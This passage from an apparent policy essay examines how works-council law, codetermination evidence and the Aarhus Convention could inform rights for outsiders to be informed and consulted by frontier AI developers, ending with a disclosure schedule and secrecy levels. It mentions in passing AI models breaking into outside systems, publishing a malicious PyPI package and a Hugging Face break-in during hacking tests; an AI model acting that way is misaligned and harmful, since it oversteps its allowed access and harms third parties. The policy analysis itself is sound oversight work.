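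The Act already has an emergency rule for hiring and transfers. If the matter is urgent, the employer can go ahead before the council has given its view, but must tell the council immediately. If the council disputes the urgency, the employer has three days to go to court. Section 87 has no equivalent. The hiring rule looks like a sensible compromise, and a similar rule might suit a developer that has to fix a security flaw overnight.

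According to Covington, the governing coalition wants employers to be able to introduce AI more easily and quickly, and expects the employers' associations and unions to propose how. They have not yet done so. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in a joint paper on the opportunities AI offers the economy but not on the role of codetermination.

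### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

A works council in Hamburg discovered the limits of section 87 in January 2024. Its employer, a global maker of medical technology, let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools at work, voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The company had published guidelines on its intranet for using AI (Loschelder, 2024).

The council asked the city's labour court for a temporary injunction that would ban the tools and make the company take the material down. It claimed that the company had grossly violated the council's codetermination rights.

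The court refused. According to Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*, it saw no risk that the employer would use ChatGPT to monitor staff, because they used it voluntarily and only through a browser. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, notes that the company had not installed ChatGPT on its own systems. The court also found that the guidelines told people how to do their work, which is outside the council's say over workplace conduct. It rejected an argument based on health protection too (Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*).

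The ruling is easy to defend on the wording of section 87, but its effect is a little perverse. An employer probably needs the council's agreement to buy staff accounts that give managers usage figures, but it doesn't need agreement to tell staff to open private accounts and pay for the tool themselves. Private accounts make staff safer from surveillance by their boss, but staff bear the cost and may put company documents into accounts the company doesn't control.

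The council still had weaker rights to be informed and consulted, which apply when an employer plans to use AI to change how people work, whether or not the software monitors anyone. But these rights would not have given the council what it asked for. Covington lists injunctions against a rollout among the remedies under section 87, and only claims to be informed and consulted under sections 80 and 90.

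Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, write that they obtained the ruling and that it was the first on the subject. A lower court issued it in urgent proceedings, so a higher court could rule differently. Rödl, in *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024), uses the case to ask whether a council can always have a say in AI systems, and on this evidence it can't. Germany's upper house, the Federal Council, later asked the government to strengthen works councils' rights over AI and employee data, as heise online reports.

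The outcome depended largely on who held the accounts. Any right for outsiders that depends on one feature of a product or decision would encourage the same kind of avoidance. If the duty to consult began at "release", for example, a developer might start calling its releases previews.

### European Works Councils

A local works council has little influence over decisions made at a head office in another country. Since 1994, an EU directive has provided for European Works Councils, which represent a multinational's employees across borders. A company qualifies if it has at least 1,000 employees in the European Economic Area, including at least 150 in each of two member states (Mondaq). Google is big enough to qualify, but a developer with nearly all its staff in San Francisco might not.

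These councils have a right to be informed and consulted, but not to co-decide, and they deal only with matters that affect staff in more than one country. In 2018 the European Commission found weaknesses in how companies consulted them, in their access to courts and in the penalties. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) is meant to fix these weaknesses.

Under the revised rules, representatives must be able to give an opinion before the company adopts its decision. They must also get information early enough, and in enough detail, to assess the likely effects in depth. The EU deliberately set no fixed number of days. Consultation must happen within a reasonable time that takes account of urgency, so a company can speed it up in a crisis.

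The directive goes further than section 90 of the German Act on replies. Representatives who give their opinion within a reasonable time are entitled to a written response, with reasons, before the company decides. A company that announces a factory closure and sends its reasons later has broken this rule.

The revision also makes it harder for companies to overuse secrecy. A company can share information in confidence only to protect a legitimate interest, which it must judge by objective criteria set in national law. It has to explain why the information is confidential and, where possible, for how long. It can refuse to share information only if sharing would seriously harm the business, and it must give its reasons. Representatives can challenge either decision in court, and member states may require companies to get permission before they withhold anything.

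Member states will also have to introduce financial penalties, large enough to deter, for companies that break the rules on timing and replies. The penalties must reflect how serious the failure was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate. They must also take account of the company's annual turnover, or deter the company just as effectively in some other way. Companies will normally have to pay the council's reasonable legal costs, unless the member state finds another way to ensure that a lack of money doesn't keep councils out of court.

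The directive also ends an exemption for companies that had made their own arrangements before 1996 (Global Workplace Insider, *Revision of the European Works Council Directive*, 2025). But most of the new rules apply only from January 2, 2029, so nobody knows yet how well they will work. The directive itself also doesn't cancel a decision that a company makes without consulting anyone, so a rich company in a hurry might prefer to pay the penalty.

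### The parts of the machine

The German and European systems have eight components that a right for outsiders would also need. The company boards discussed in the last section lacked several of them.

1. An electorate. For a works council, this is the workplace's staff, including some temporary workers.
2. A trigger. Section 90 uses a plan to change the work, and section 87 uses a device that can monitor people. A broad trigger leads to arguments about when it applies, while a narrow one is easier to avoid.
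3. A deadline. The company has to ask before it decides, and the representatives have to answer before their time runs out. Without the first half, they learn of the plan from a press release, as Axon's board nearly did. Without the second, they can stall.
4. An expert. The representatives need someone who understands the technology, at the company's expense but not on its side.
5. A secrecy duty. It has to bind the representatives, so that the company will talk to them, and it has to limit what the company can call secret.
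6. A reply. European Works Councils will get one in writing before the decision. A works council in Germany mostly has to rely on discussion.
7. An arbiter. Somebody other than the company must settle disputes about what it has to disclose or whether it may proceed. The conciliation committee does this in Germany, with the labour courts behind it. Axon's board had nobody.
8. A sanction. An employer can shrug off a €10,000 fine, but it can't shrug off a void dismissal.

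The parts depend on one another. An expert is little help to a council that hears about the system after the agency has signed the contract, and an arbiter has nothing to decide if nobody can prove that the agency had a plan.

### AI used on staff and AI for sale

All these rights concern what an employer does to its own workforce. So does Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, which, as Covington explains, requires an employer to inform workers' representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system in the workplace. The duty does not extend to AI that the company sells.

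Suppose a frontier developer had a large office in Munich with a works council. The developer would need the council's agreement on the terms before using AI to grade its engineers, but not before releasing a model that translates better than most professionals. The council's economic committee might well hear about the release in advance, because section 106 covers production plans. But it would be given this information to protect the developer's own employees. If the release date was a trade secret, a committee member who warned professional translators could go to prison.

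The developer might even claim that it doesn't need an economic committee, because the Act exempts organisations whose aims are directly and predominantly scientific, but a company that sells millions of subscriptions would find that hard to argue.

The 240 employees at the agency in Leipzig can bargain over the log and, if necessary, over compensation. The freelancers who used to translate whatever the staff had no time for can't bargain over either. Neither group has any right to hear from the developer whose model now writes the drafts.

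## What codetermination has achieved and whether it fits outsiders

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to take part in running a company. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that workers with power over a firm would begin "eating it up", taking money that should have gone into investment until everyone was poorer. Unions mostly hoped that codetermination would shift power to workers and raise their pay. If either had happened, it would be a reason to expect something similar when translators or software maintainers get a say over AI.

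Companies with codetermination are usually bigger and more unionised than companies without it, so economists can't test these predictions just by comparing the two groups. A political compromise in Germany in 1994 made a fairer comparison possible.

### The German cutoff of August 1994

Until then, nearly every German stock corporation had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board, however few people it employed. The government wanted to end this requirement for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed to end it only for companies incorporated on or after August 10. Older companies have had to keep their worker directors ever since.

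*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares companies incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those incorporated in the two years after. A company registered in June 1994 and one registered that October should be alike in most respects, except that only the first must have worker directors. To check that age alone didn't explain any differences, the paper makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. Founders had little chance to time their incorporation around the cutoff, since parliament passed the law within weeks of the compromise, and there was no rush of new companies just after the cutoff.

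Worker seats on company boards raised pay very little, if at all. After adjusting for differences in the companies' workforces, the estimated effect on wages was between 0.4% and 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the main comparisons rule out an effect above about 4%. Worker directors also didn't win employees a larger share of the gains when a company did well. In companies without them, 10% higher output per worker was associated with about 0.7% higher pay, and the figure was almost the same in companies with them. Employees didn't stay noticeably longer either, so the jobs were probably not much better in other ways.

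But the workers did not run down the firm's capital. Companies with worker directors had 56% to 80% more fixed assets per employee, depending on the comparison. These estimates are too imprecise to conclude that worker directors cause a surge in investment, but they make a collapse in investment unlikely. Output per worker was 2% to 8% higher, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way.

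### A right to speak in Finland

Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991, which is more relevant to outsiders because in practice it was close to a right to information and consultation. Employees of companies with at least 150 staff became entitled to representation, and each company and its employees could negotiate the form it took. If they couldn't agree, employees got a fifth of the seats on a body the company chose. Most companies put the representatives on the management team, where they could attend and speak but almost never vote.

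*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared Finnish companies that were above and below the 150-employee line in 1988, before and after the law took effect. Productivity rose by about 7% in the companies above the line, relative to those below it. The annual share of employees who lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Wages rose by perhaps 2%, and employees rated their jobs slightly better, but they took as much sick leave as before and were about as likely to move to another employer. Finland was in a severe recession at the time, with unemployment rising from 3.5% to about 16.5%, so the effect on layoffs may not carry over to better years.

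Representatives without votes may have achieved this by carrying information between managers and staff, which is mostly what they described doing. Managers may have learned about problems on the shop floor, and staff may have learned that the company really had no orders, which makes it easier to agree on alternatives to layoffs. The representatives probably didn't change the company's strategy. When Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 representatives in 2020, fewer than 5% thought they could influence decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One said in an interview that "everything comes already decided".

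This is the best evidence that a right to be heard can be useful without the power to block decisions. But it comes from people who knew the work from the inside, and many outsiders lack that knowledge.

### Norway's misleading wage premium

Norwegian workers who move to a company with worker directors earn about 4% more than former colleagues who move between companies without them. Their pay is also steadier. When the value a company produces falls by 10%, wages fall by 0.9% in companies without worker directors and 0.2% in companies with them.

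*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that the wage advantage at companies with worker directors disappeared once company size and union membership were taken into account. Norwegian law gives workers a right to board seats once a company reaches a certain size. At that size, the share of companies with worker directors jumps but wages don't. Wages also didn't rise when a company added worker directors for the first time. Blandhol and colleagues conclude that workers would not gain from a law requiring such seats.

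Anyone who studies consultation by AI developers will face the same problem. If developers that consult outsiders have fewer incidents, consultation may not be the reason, because careful companies are more likely to consult.

### Neither paralysis nor a shift in power

Other evidence points the same way. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) summarises a study of ten major reforms in 14 European countries. The study found no significant effect on growth in wages, productivity or GDP per person, although its margins of error were wide. In 2015, France, where relations between employers and unions are much more hostile, required companies with over 1,000 employees to have worker directors. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) examines that reform, and Jäger and Schoefer describe the paper's results as similar.

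There is little support for the fear that giving workers a voice paralyses companies. Companies don't seem to keep their headcount just below the thresholds at which the rules begin to apply, as they probably would if the rules were a heavy burden. *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace*, a review of the field by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), cites a survey in which 61% of Swedish directors thought worker representation on boards did more good than harm, and 9% thought the opposite.

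However, almost all of this evidence concerns weak rights. Where workers hold a third of board seats, shareholders can always outvote them. One French worker director said in 2010 that they had never managed to overturn a vote since first being elected in 1999. There is much less evidence on stronger arrangements, such as German works councils and the equal boards of the German coal and steel industry. Jäger and colleagues tentatively suggest that strong works councils may slightly raise wages and perhaps productivity. The German and Finnish studies therefore do not show that a veto over AI releases would be harmless.

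The hope for a shift in power fares worse. A translator who expects consultation to protect her income will probably be disappointed, since employees with seats on the board have gained hardly any income from them. Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for the small effects, and each has a different implication for outsiders:

- The laws give workers little authority. A right to information and consultation would give outsiders little authority too.
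- Many European managers already talk to their staff informally, so a formal right adds little. Developers seldom talk to the people who maintain code repositories before a hacking test, so in their case a right could add much more.
- Unions, industry-wide wage agreements and labour laws already solve many of the problems that codetermination might address. Most outsiders have nothing comparable, which leaves more for the right to do but less pressure to make companies take it seriously.

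These studies also measure pay, investment and output, none of which would have changed if a representative's question had led Anthropic to discover that its test environment was connected to the internet.

### The Spanish committee's case for co-decision

Spain's 1978 constitution requires public authorities to promote participation in companies. Yolanda Díaz, the labour minister, says in The Nation's *Spain's Left Has a New Frontier* that successive governments did not act on this promise. In February 2025 she asked the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, led by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, how to fulfil it. Ferreras presented the committee's report, *Two Promises to Those Who Work* (2026), to Díaz a year later. *Towards a Right to Shape AI* (2026), a booklet from June, explains what the report means for AI.

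The committee starts from the idea that a company governs its workers. The company directs much of their lives, and they put their time, skills and health into it, as shareholders put in money. Yet only shareholders choose who runs it. The committee therefore applies the democratic principle that people should consent to the power that governs them. It thinks AI makes this more urgent because companies use AI to hire, direct, monitor and evaluate people, and because AI can change what a worker's skills are worth. It argues that information and consultation are not enough, since companies too often choose technology to cut costs.

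Three of its proposals bear on AI developers.

**Co-decision on workplace AI.** A works council could shape, approve or veto any AI system that affects work. In a multinational, the system would need majority approval from both the company's board and its European Works Council. The company would also pay for two experts a year, one of them an AI specialist. Under this rule, the staff of the translation agency in Leipzig could have blocked the drafting system itself as well as the log of their work.

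The booklet proposes that employees choose a third of the board in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. It presents the one-half share as German practice, although in Germany only coal and steel companies have true parity.

A developer would have to identify everyone whose labour goes into its models, including annotators and moderators who work for contractors abroad, so that it could include them in its system of representation. The committee calls all of these workers "labor investors", regardless of their contracts.

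The third proposal is the most useful for affected groups. Data workers often can't organise because they don't know who else does the same work for the same developer. A published account of the supply chain would help them find one another, even if it never led to a board seat.

But the category may be hard to limit. The booklet suggests that people who produce user data for AI should count as labour investors, and recommends an international deliberation on who else should. Counting unpaid forum posts as labour would bring a large share of internet users into the electorate, while excluding them would leave out volunteer moderators whose forums trained a model. However broadly a legislature defines labour, the definition won't cover people who were harmed but contributed nothing, such as the owners of the systems that Claude broke into.

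The committee expects its definition to lead to legal disputes, great difficulty in checking data across countries, and resistance from companies that rely on outsourcing. It proposes starting experimentally and using AI to reduce the paperwork. It also cites an EU directive that, it says, requires online platforms to report all their workers to tax authorities, including those who are not formally employees.

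Employers had objected before the report came out. When the government set up the committee, HR Policy Global's *Spain* complained that its members were all academics and warned of new restrictions on management. Nearly all the members were academics, but that doesn't show whether they are right. The warning was fair, because the proposals would greatly restrict management.

A better objection is that the committee promises more than the evidence supports. It expects worker directors to narrow pay gaps within companies, but Jäger and colleagues found no such effect in Germany. It also expects productivity gains, but the clearest gain, in Finland, came from a right without a veto. The committee could reply that the effects were small because the rights were weak, which is plausible but untested. The booklet also names no arbiter for deadlocks between a board and a works council, whereas German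 law provides a conciliation committee.

Co-decision for employees could also work against other affected people. The proposed veto covers AI used in customer relations and in providing services. If a hospital wanted an AI interpreter for patients who speak Quechua, its staff interpreters could vote against it, while the patients would have no vote despite having at least as much at stake.

### What employees have that outsiders lack

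Employees have several advantages that help make codetermination work. The company has a list of its employees, so they can hold an election. They depend on the company for a living, which gives them a reason to take part. They see its work every day. They can strike, at least through their union. They also want the company to survive.

Few outsiders have all of these. The table gives a rough judgement for the main affected groups.

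| Group | Is there a list of members? | Do they depend on the developer? | Do they see its work? | Can they withhold anything? | Do they want it to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers | Yes, but contractors hold it | Yes, for income | A small part of it | Their labour, though contractors can replace them | Mostly |
| Maintainers of public code | Yes, for registered maintainers | Very little | Only what reaches their repository | Some cooperation | Not especially |
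| Freelance translators | Only those in associations | No, but it can take their work | Only the finished product | Very little | Often not |
| People in the training data | No | No | No | New work, but not what the developer already has | Not especially |
| Residents near a data centre | Yes, the electoral roll | Some, for jobs or tax revenue | Only the building | Their support for a permit | Opinions differ |
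| Users who rely on one model | Yes, but the developer holds it | Yes | The product, every day | Their subscriptions | Yes |
| Children | Yes, through schools | Some do | The product, if they use it | Very little | Hard to say |
| People abroad who never use AI | No | No | No | No | Not especially |

Data workers are the most like employees, and their main obstacle is that they formally work for someone else, which the Spanish proposal addresses. Users who rely on one model come next, but a developer would have to let them contact one another without disclosing its customer list.

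A missing list makes choosing representatives harder but not impossible, because there are methods other than election. The bigger difficulty is that outsiders can't see the company's work. When the agency in Leipzig installs new software, employees notice, and the works council can ask why nobody told it. People outside a frontier developer can't tell when a training run has started. They therefore need a stricter duty of disclosure than employees do, and someone with inside access, perhaps an embedded evaluator, to check that the developer has reported everything it should.

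Outsiders' inability to strike may matter even more. German works councils can't call strikes, but managers know that unions can. Jäger and colleagues show that codetermination mostly came to countries where strong labour movements had already forced employers to negotiate, and that unions saw it as a supplement to collective bargaining. Most outsiders would have no collective bargaining to supplement. The maintainers of PyPI could in principle refuse to host a developer's own packages, but this would harm everyone who uses them. Without leverage of their own, outsiders would depend on a court or regulator from the start.

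Workers' interest in their company's survival has more mixed effects. It helps explain why worker directors are so cooperative. "Everyone is concerned with the long-term survival of the company," an Austrian worker director told interviewers. A translator outside the company may hope that the developer's next model never comes out. She is less likely to defer to managers, which makes her a better critic, but she also has less to lose if a secret gets out. A consultative body of outsiders would probably be more argumentative than a works council, and relying on its members' goodwill to protect confidential information would be unwise.

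For the same reason, a developer's employees can't represent outsiders. An engineer whose job depends on a successful launch may care about translators, but their interests in the release date differ.

### Rights without a job in the Aarhus Convention

Environmental law gives rights to people whose only connection to a company is that they may have to breathe its emissions. The main treaty is the Aarhus Convention, which European governments negotiated through the United Nations and signed in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998. It has more than 40 parties, including the European Union but not the United States. It gives the public three kinds of rights.

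The first is access to information. Anyone, regardless of citizenship or place of residence, can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority must answer as soon as possible and within a month, or two months if the request is large or complicated. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing. When there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, authorities must immediately give the people who may be affected any information they hold that could help them protect themselves, without waiting for a request.

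Authorities can refuse disclosure for reasons including national defence, public security, personal privacy, intellectual property and commercial confidentiality. The treaty requires them to read these exceptions narrowly and to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A company can keep its industrial process confidential, but not information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

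That distinction would suit AI well, since affected groups mostly need to know about a model's effects. The analogy fails on security, because a chemical plant's neighbours can't use its emissions figures to attack anyone, whereas a published list of what a model can hack would help criminals.

The second right is participation. Before an authority permits certain projects, such as refineries, large power stations and waste plants, it must notify the "public concerned" early, while all options are still open. The term covers anyone the decision is likely to affect or who has an interest in it, and environmental groups that meet the requirements of national law qualify automatically. All of them can see the relevant documents and comment in writing or at a hearing. The authority must take due account of the comments and publish its decision with reasons, though it can still approve the project.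 It must allow reasonable time for this stage, but no set number of days is required.

The third is review. People whose requests an authority refuses or ignores can go to a court or another independent body. The public concerned can also challenge a permit. The procedures must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive.

A committee of nine independent members monitors compliance with the treaty. Unusually for a treaty, any member of the public can complain to it about a government. The committee investigates and makes recommendations, and the parties to the treaty can then declare a country in breach, issue a caution or suspend some of its privileges under the treaty. The committee can't cancel a permit, fine anyone or award damages. It is also slow. In 2008 the legal charity ClientEarth complained that environmental groups could hardly ever get the EU's courts to hear them. The committee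 concluded in 2017 that the EU was in breach, and the EU changed its rules in 2021.

The convention's biggest limitation for AI is that it binds public authorities. People near a planned refinery can take part because the refinery needs a permit, and the official deciding on the permit must listen to them first. In most countries a developer needs no permit to start a training run or release a model, so if the convention were copied word for word, affected groups such as translators would have no permit procedure in which to be heard.

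### Choosing parts from each model

A right for outsiders should follow the Aarhus Convention on who qualifies, so that it would cover people affected by a decision, wherever they live and whoever employs them. As in works council law, the duty to inform and consult them should fall directly on the developer. If governments later license frontier models, the licensing authority could hold the consultation instead, as licensing authorities do for refineries.

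The works council's early notice, secrecy duty and paid expert also suit outsiders such as the maintainers of a code repository, who may need to know about a hacking test that the public can't safely hear about. An Aarhus request would be useless to them, since the test could be over within the month allowed for a reply.

The Aarhus Convention is the better template for information that can be public, such as a data centre's water use or the date a developer will retire a model. It also includes a rule against overusing commercial secrecy, a duty to warn people of imminent danger, and a complaints procedure that doesn't require membership of any organisation. Its compliance committee would be a poor choice as the only enforcer.

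Co-decision is the part of codetermination that fits outsiders least well. There is little evidence on strong forms of it even for employees, and most outsiders have no settled electorate to hold their representatives to account. Data workers have the best claim to an exception, on matters such as their own pay and exposure to violent material, because they differ from the employees co-decision was designed for only in their contracts.

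## Drafting the rights: content, timing, secrecy and reply

Most outsiders, then, would hold rights to information and consultation but no veto. The law still needs to specify which decisions those rights cover, what the developer must disclose and when, what it may keep secret, and what counts as a reply.

### What a lay body can do

People who want the public to help govern AI may have different jobs in mind. A body of non-specialists could set values, including how much risk is acceptable. It could diagnose a technical incident, choose the response to an emergency, or review afterwards whether a company behaved properly.

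There is a good case for limiting a citizens' assembly to the values and the review. The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate weren't climate scientists, but they turned a national target for cutting emissions into detailed policies. Diagnosis needs specialists who can start immediately, and it may involve details that are unsafe to share. In an emergency, an assembly can contribute only the limits it has already set.

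OpenAI's troubles in the summer of 2026 are a useful test of this division. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had given no earlier model. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Only specialists can check whether Astra has these abilities. But OpenAI also had to decide who would get them first, and it chose a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. A lay body could have a sensible opinion on whether hospitals should come before banks, or whether unpaid maintainers of public code should get early access. It could also have a sensible opinion on OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to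 people.

The division is too strict about diagnosis when a body represents a particular group, because that group may have evidence that a random sample of the public would not. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the PyPI maintainers' records were presumably some of the best evidence of who had downloaded it.

It also treats an emergency as a single moment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff get an urgent alert when the company's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. No outside body could take part in a decision that fast. But after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until August 28, more than five weeks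 after it disclosed the incident. That was plenty of time to ask outsiders what it should have in place before restarting. The law should therefore treat the restart as a separate decision from the pause.

Review suits a lay body well, provided that the reviewers are not judging a rule they wrote themselves, and that somebody kept the documents.

The four jobs leave out the most obvious reason to consult affected groups, which is to find out how a decision will affect them. When a developer retires a model, the people who depend on it need to tell the company what will stop working, which doesn't require them to set values or diagnose anything.

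### What to share before training

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal on early disclosure. It starts from the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, which included being transparent about risk unless the danger or commercial cost of disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society.

Belfield lists eight things a company could disclose before a large training run: the expected dates, the computing power, the kinds of data, the model's expected abilities and risks, the plan for monitoring it during training, the location and energy source of the computers, the security around them, and who will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Companies already hold all of this information, so compiling it should cost little compared with the run.

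Some of the items can also be checked against one another. Computing power, training time and the amount of data roughly predict how capable a model will be, so a company that reports an enormous training run but expects a modest model should explain the mismatch.

Belfield has two audiences in mind, the public and "trusted actors" such as the company's home government, and a translators' body is neither. For most of the commercially sensitive items, Belfield says that someone must weigh the costs against the benefits but doesn't say which are greater.

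The balance is easier to strike for a particular group, because each group needs so little of the list. Residents near a data centre need the location and the energy source. Translators, and the job centres and retraining providers that Belfield mentions, need to know roughly when a model will arrive and how good it will be at translation. None of them needs to know the computing power to the nearest order of magnitude. Companies could make public the names of the outside testers and how much time the testers will have, since they usually publish something similar after training.

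### A disclosure schedule

The table applies this to the developer decisions that matter most to outsiders. Hacking tests have their own row because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The notice periods are judgement calls, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Decision | Trigger | Documents owed | Notice | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labour sourcing | The company is about to sign or renew a large contract | Contractors' names, pay and working conditions, kinds of data | 30 days | Consultation |
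| Start of training | Managers approve the computing power for a large run | Expected dates and abilities, location, energy source, outside testers and their time | 30 days | Information |
| Model constitution | A draft exists that the company means to adopt | The draft, with changes marked and explained | 8 weeks | Consultation |
| Risk thresholds | A draft exists that the company means to adopt | Old and new thresholds, and what happens when a model reaches one | 8 weeks | Consultation |
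| Hacking test with safeguards off | The company books the test | Dates, host, proof that the network is isolated, emergency contact | 14 days | Consultation |
| Internal use | A model passes the checks for use by staff | Summary of safety tests, compared with the previous model | Same day | Information |
| Release | The company sets its first target date for giving any outsider access | Updated test summary, safeguards, likely effects on affected groups | 14 days | Information, or 3 weeks' consultation if the release is exceptional |
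| Incident response | The company has good reason to think outsiders are at risk | What happened, who is exposed, how they can protect themselves | At once to people at risk, 72 hours to the body | Information, then consultation before any restart |
| Withdrawal | The company proposes to retire a model | Proposed date, replacement, known differences | 90 days | Consultation |

If a company changes a plan after giving notice of it, it would have two working days to tell the body.

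Most of the triggers are points at which a careful company already pauses for checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. OpenAI also says it puts Astra and similar models through an alignment evaluation that can block their internal use. So the summary owed at that stage should already exist, at least in draft.

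The release trigger has to be the first access by anyone outside the developer, or developers could avoid it by calling their releases previews. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, Astra went to selected organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users a few days later.

Fourteen days' notice won't protect a translator's income. Notice when training starts is more useful because it gives her longer to look for other work or renegotiate a contract. It is also less reliable, because at that point the company can only guess how well the model will translate.

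Early triggers also matter for safety. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier.

### Eight weeks out of ten

Suppose a developer releases a major model every ten weeks, and the law gives the body six weeks to form an opinion and the developer two weeks to reply. Those eight weeks take up 80% of the cycle and leave the developer two weeks for everything that can't happen while the body is deliberating.

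Most of the gaps in 2026 were shorter than ten weeks, and one was much shorter.

| Releases | Gap in days | Share of the gap that eight weeks would take |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 | 114% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 57 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 60 | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 | 295% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 | 69 | 81% |

A body that dealt with more than one company would be even busier. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days. If each consultation lasted eight weeks, a body that consulted on all of these models would have about three consultations open at any time (56 days ÷ 19 days). Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more flagships in the same period, and including them would raise the number to about nine.

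The percentages overstate the delay because developers work on several models at once. OpenAI was preparing training runs for future versions of Astra before it released the first one. Engineers can build the next model during consultation on the current one, so an eight-week procedure need not leave anyone idle.

It is hard to find eight weeks when the body has something to review and the company can still change its mind. At the start of training, the plan is flexible but there are no test results. By the time the results are in, the company has told its customers to expect the model, and every week of delay costs money.

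### Rules that last longer than a model

The better approach is to consult slowly on standing rules and give short notice of each release. The body would spend its eight weeks on questions such as how much less truthful a model may be than its predecessor, or how long a retired model must stay available. Before each release, the developer would give 14 days' notice and say which rules applied.

This suits lay members, because their values don't change every two months. It is also much less work. Anthropic and OpenAI together release about 19 flagships a year at the current rate. If each full consultation took a member 20 hours, she would spend 380 hours a year. If she instead spent 40 hours on each of two revisions of the rules, three hours on each of 19 notices, and 20 hours on each of three unusual releases, the total would be 197 hours. That is still a lot for someone with a job, but it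 might be manageable with pay.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which contains its risk thresholds, and that it intended to involve external organisations. It did not say which ones, or whether it would respond to their input.

Relying on standing rules is open to two serious objections. First, people find it hard to judge a rule in the abstract. For example, all the members might agree that a developer must have "appropriate safeguards", but half of them might then find the safeguards on a specific model inadequate. Second, the company has an interest in rules vague enough to fit whatever it wants to do next.

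Expiry dates help with both. If a rule lapses after, say, 18 months, the company has to defend it again in the light of the releases it allowed. Some releases should also get a consultation of their own:

- a model that reaches a risk threshold for the first time
- a release that departs from a standing rule
- a release likely to cause an affected group severe harm soon

For these, the body would have two weeks to give an opinion and the company one week to reply. GPT-6 Astra's release shows that a consultation of this length can fit before a launch. OpenAI told Axios on August 7 that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it released the model on September 3. A three-week consultation starting on August 7 would have ended on August 28, six days before the release.

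A company will usually prefer to classify a release as routine. Someone who has seen the test results therefore needs to check that classification, which is one reason to have an expert with deeper access than the members.

### Four levels of secrecy

Every document in the schedule would have one of four access levels: public, confidential to members, open only to a cleared expert, or closed to the body altogether. Each document would start as public, and the company would have to justify restricting it.

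The public level would include risk thresholds, draft constitutions, retirement dates, energy sources and the names of outside testers. It could also include the bare conclusion of a confidential assessment. For example, Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly whether it considers its security good enough, and tell the government where it stands on a five-level scale developed by RAND, a research institute.

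Members would see facts that are harmless once public but valuable beforehand, such as a release date or the week of a hacking test. These secrets should be few and short-lived. Under the earlier assumption that each of 20 members has a 1% chance of leaking any given briefing, the chance of at least one leak over 19 briefings a year is about 98%. A company should expect such dates to leak occasionally, and should keep anything that would be disastrous if published out of members' papers.

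The body's chosen expert would see the evidence itself, including full test results, transcripts and proof that a test environment is isolated. She would answer the members' questions without passing on the details. For example, she could answer yes or no if they asked whether anyone outside the company had checked that the network is disconnected.

The embedded evaluators at OpenAI show what terms such an expert might get today. In its pilot, Transluce will have access to raw records of models' reasoning and to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. In return, Transluce may report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a similar right to explain the limits of Apollo's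 work is an essential part of Apollo's own agreement. A body's expert should have the same right. To keep the company from choosing who scrutinizes it, it should be able to object to her only over security or a conflict of interest.

Even she should not be given a copy of the model, working attack code or strangers' private conversations, because nobody needs these to advise on a release.

But an affected group sometimes needs dangerous technical detail. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to V8's maintainers. A rule that kept all attack details from outsiders would have stopped the people who could fix the flaws from learning about them. The closed level therefore needs an exception for whoever can repair a flaw, even if the rest of the body learns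 nothing until it is fixed.

### Share prices and rivals

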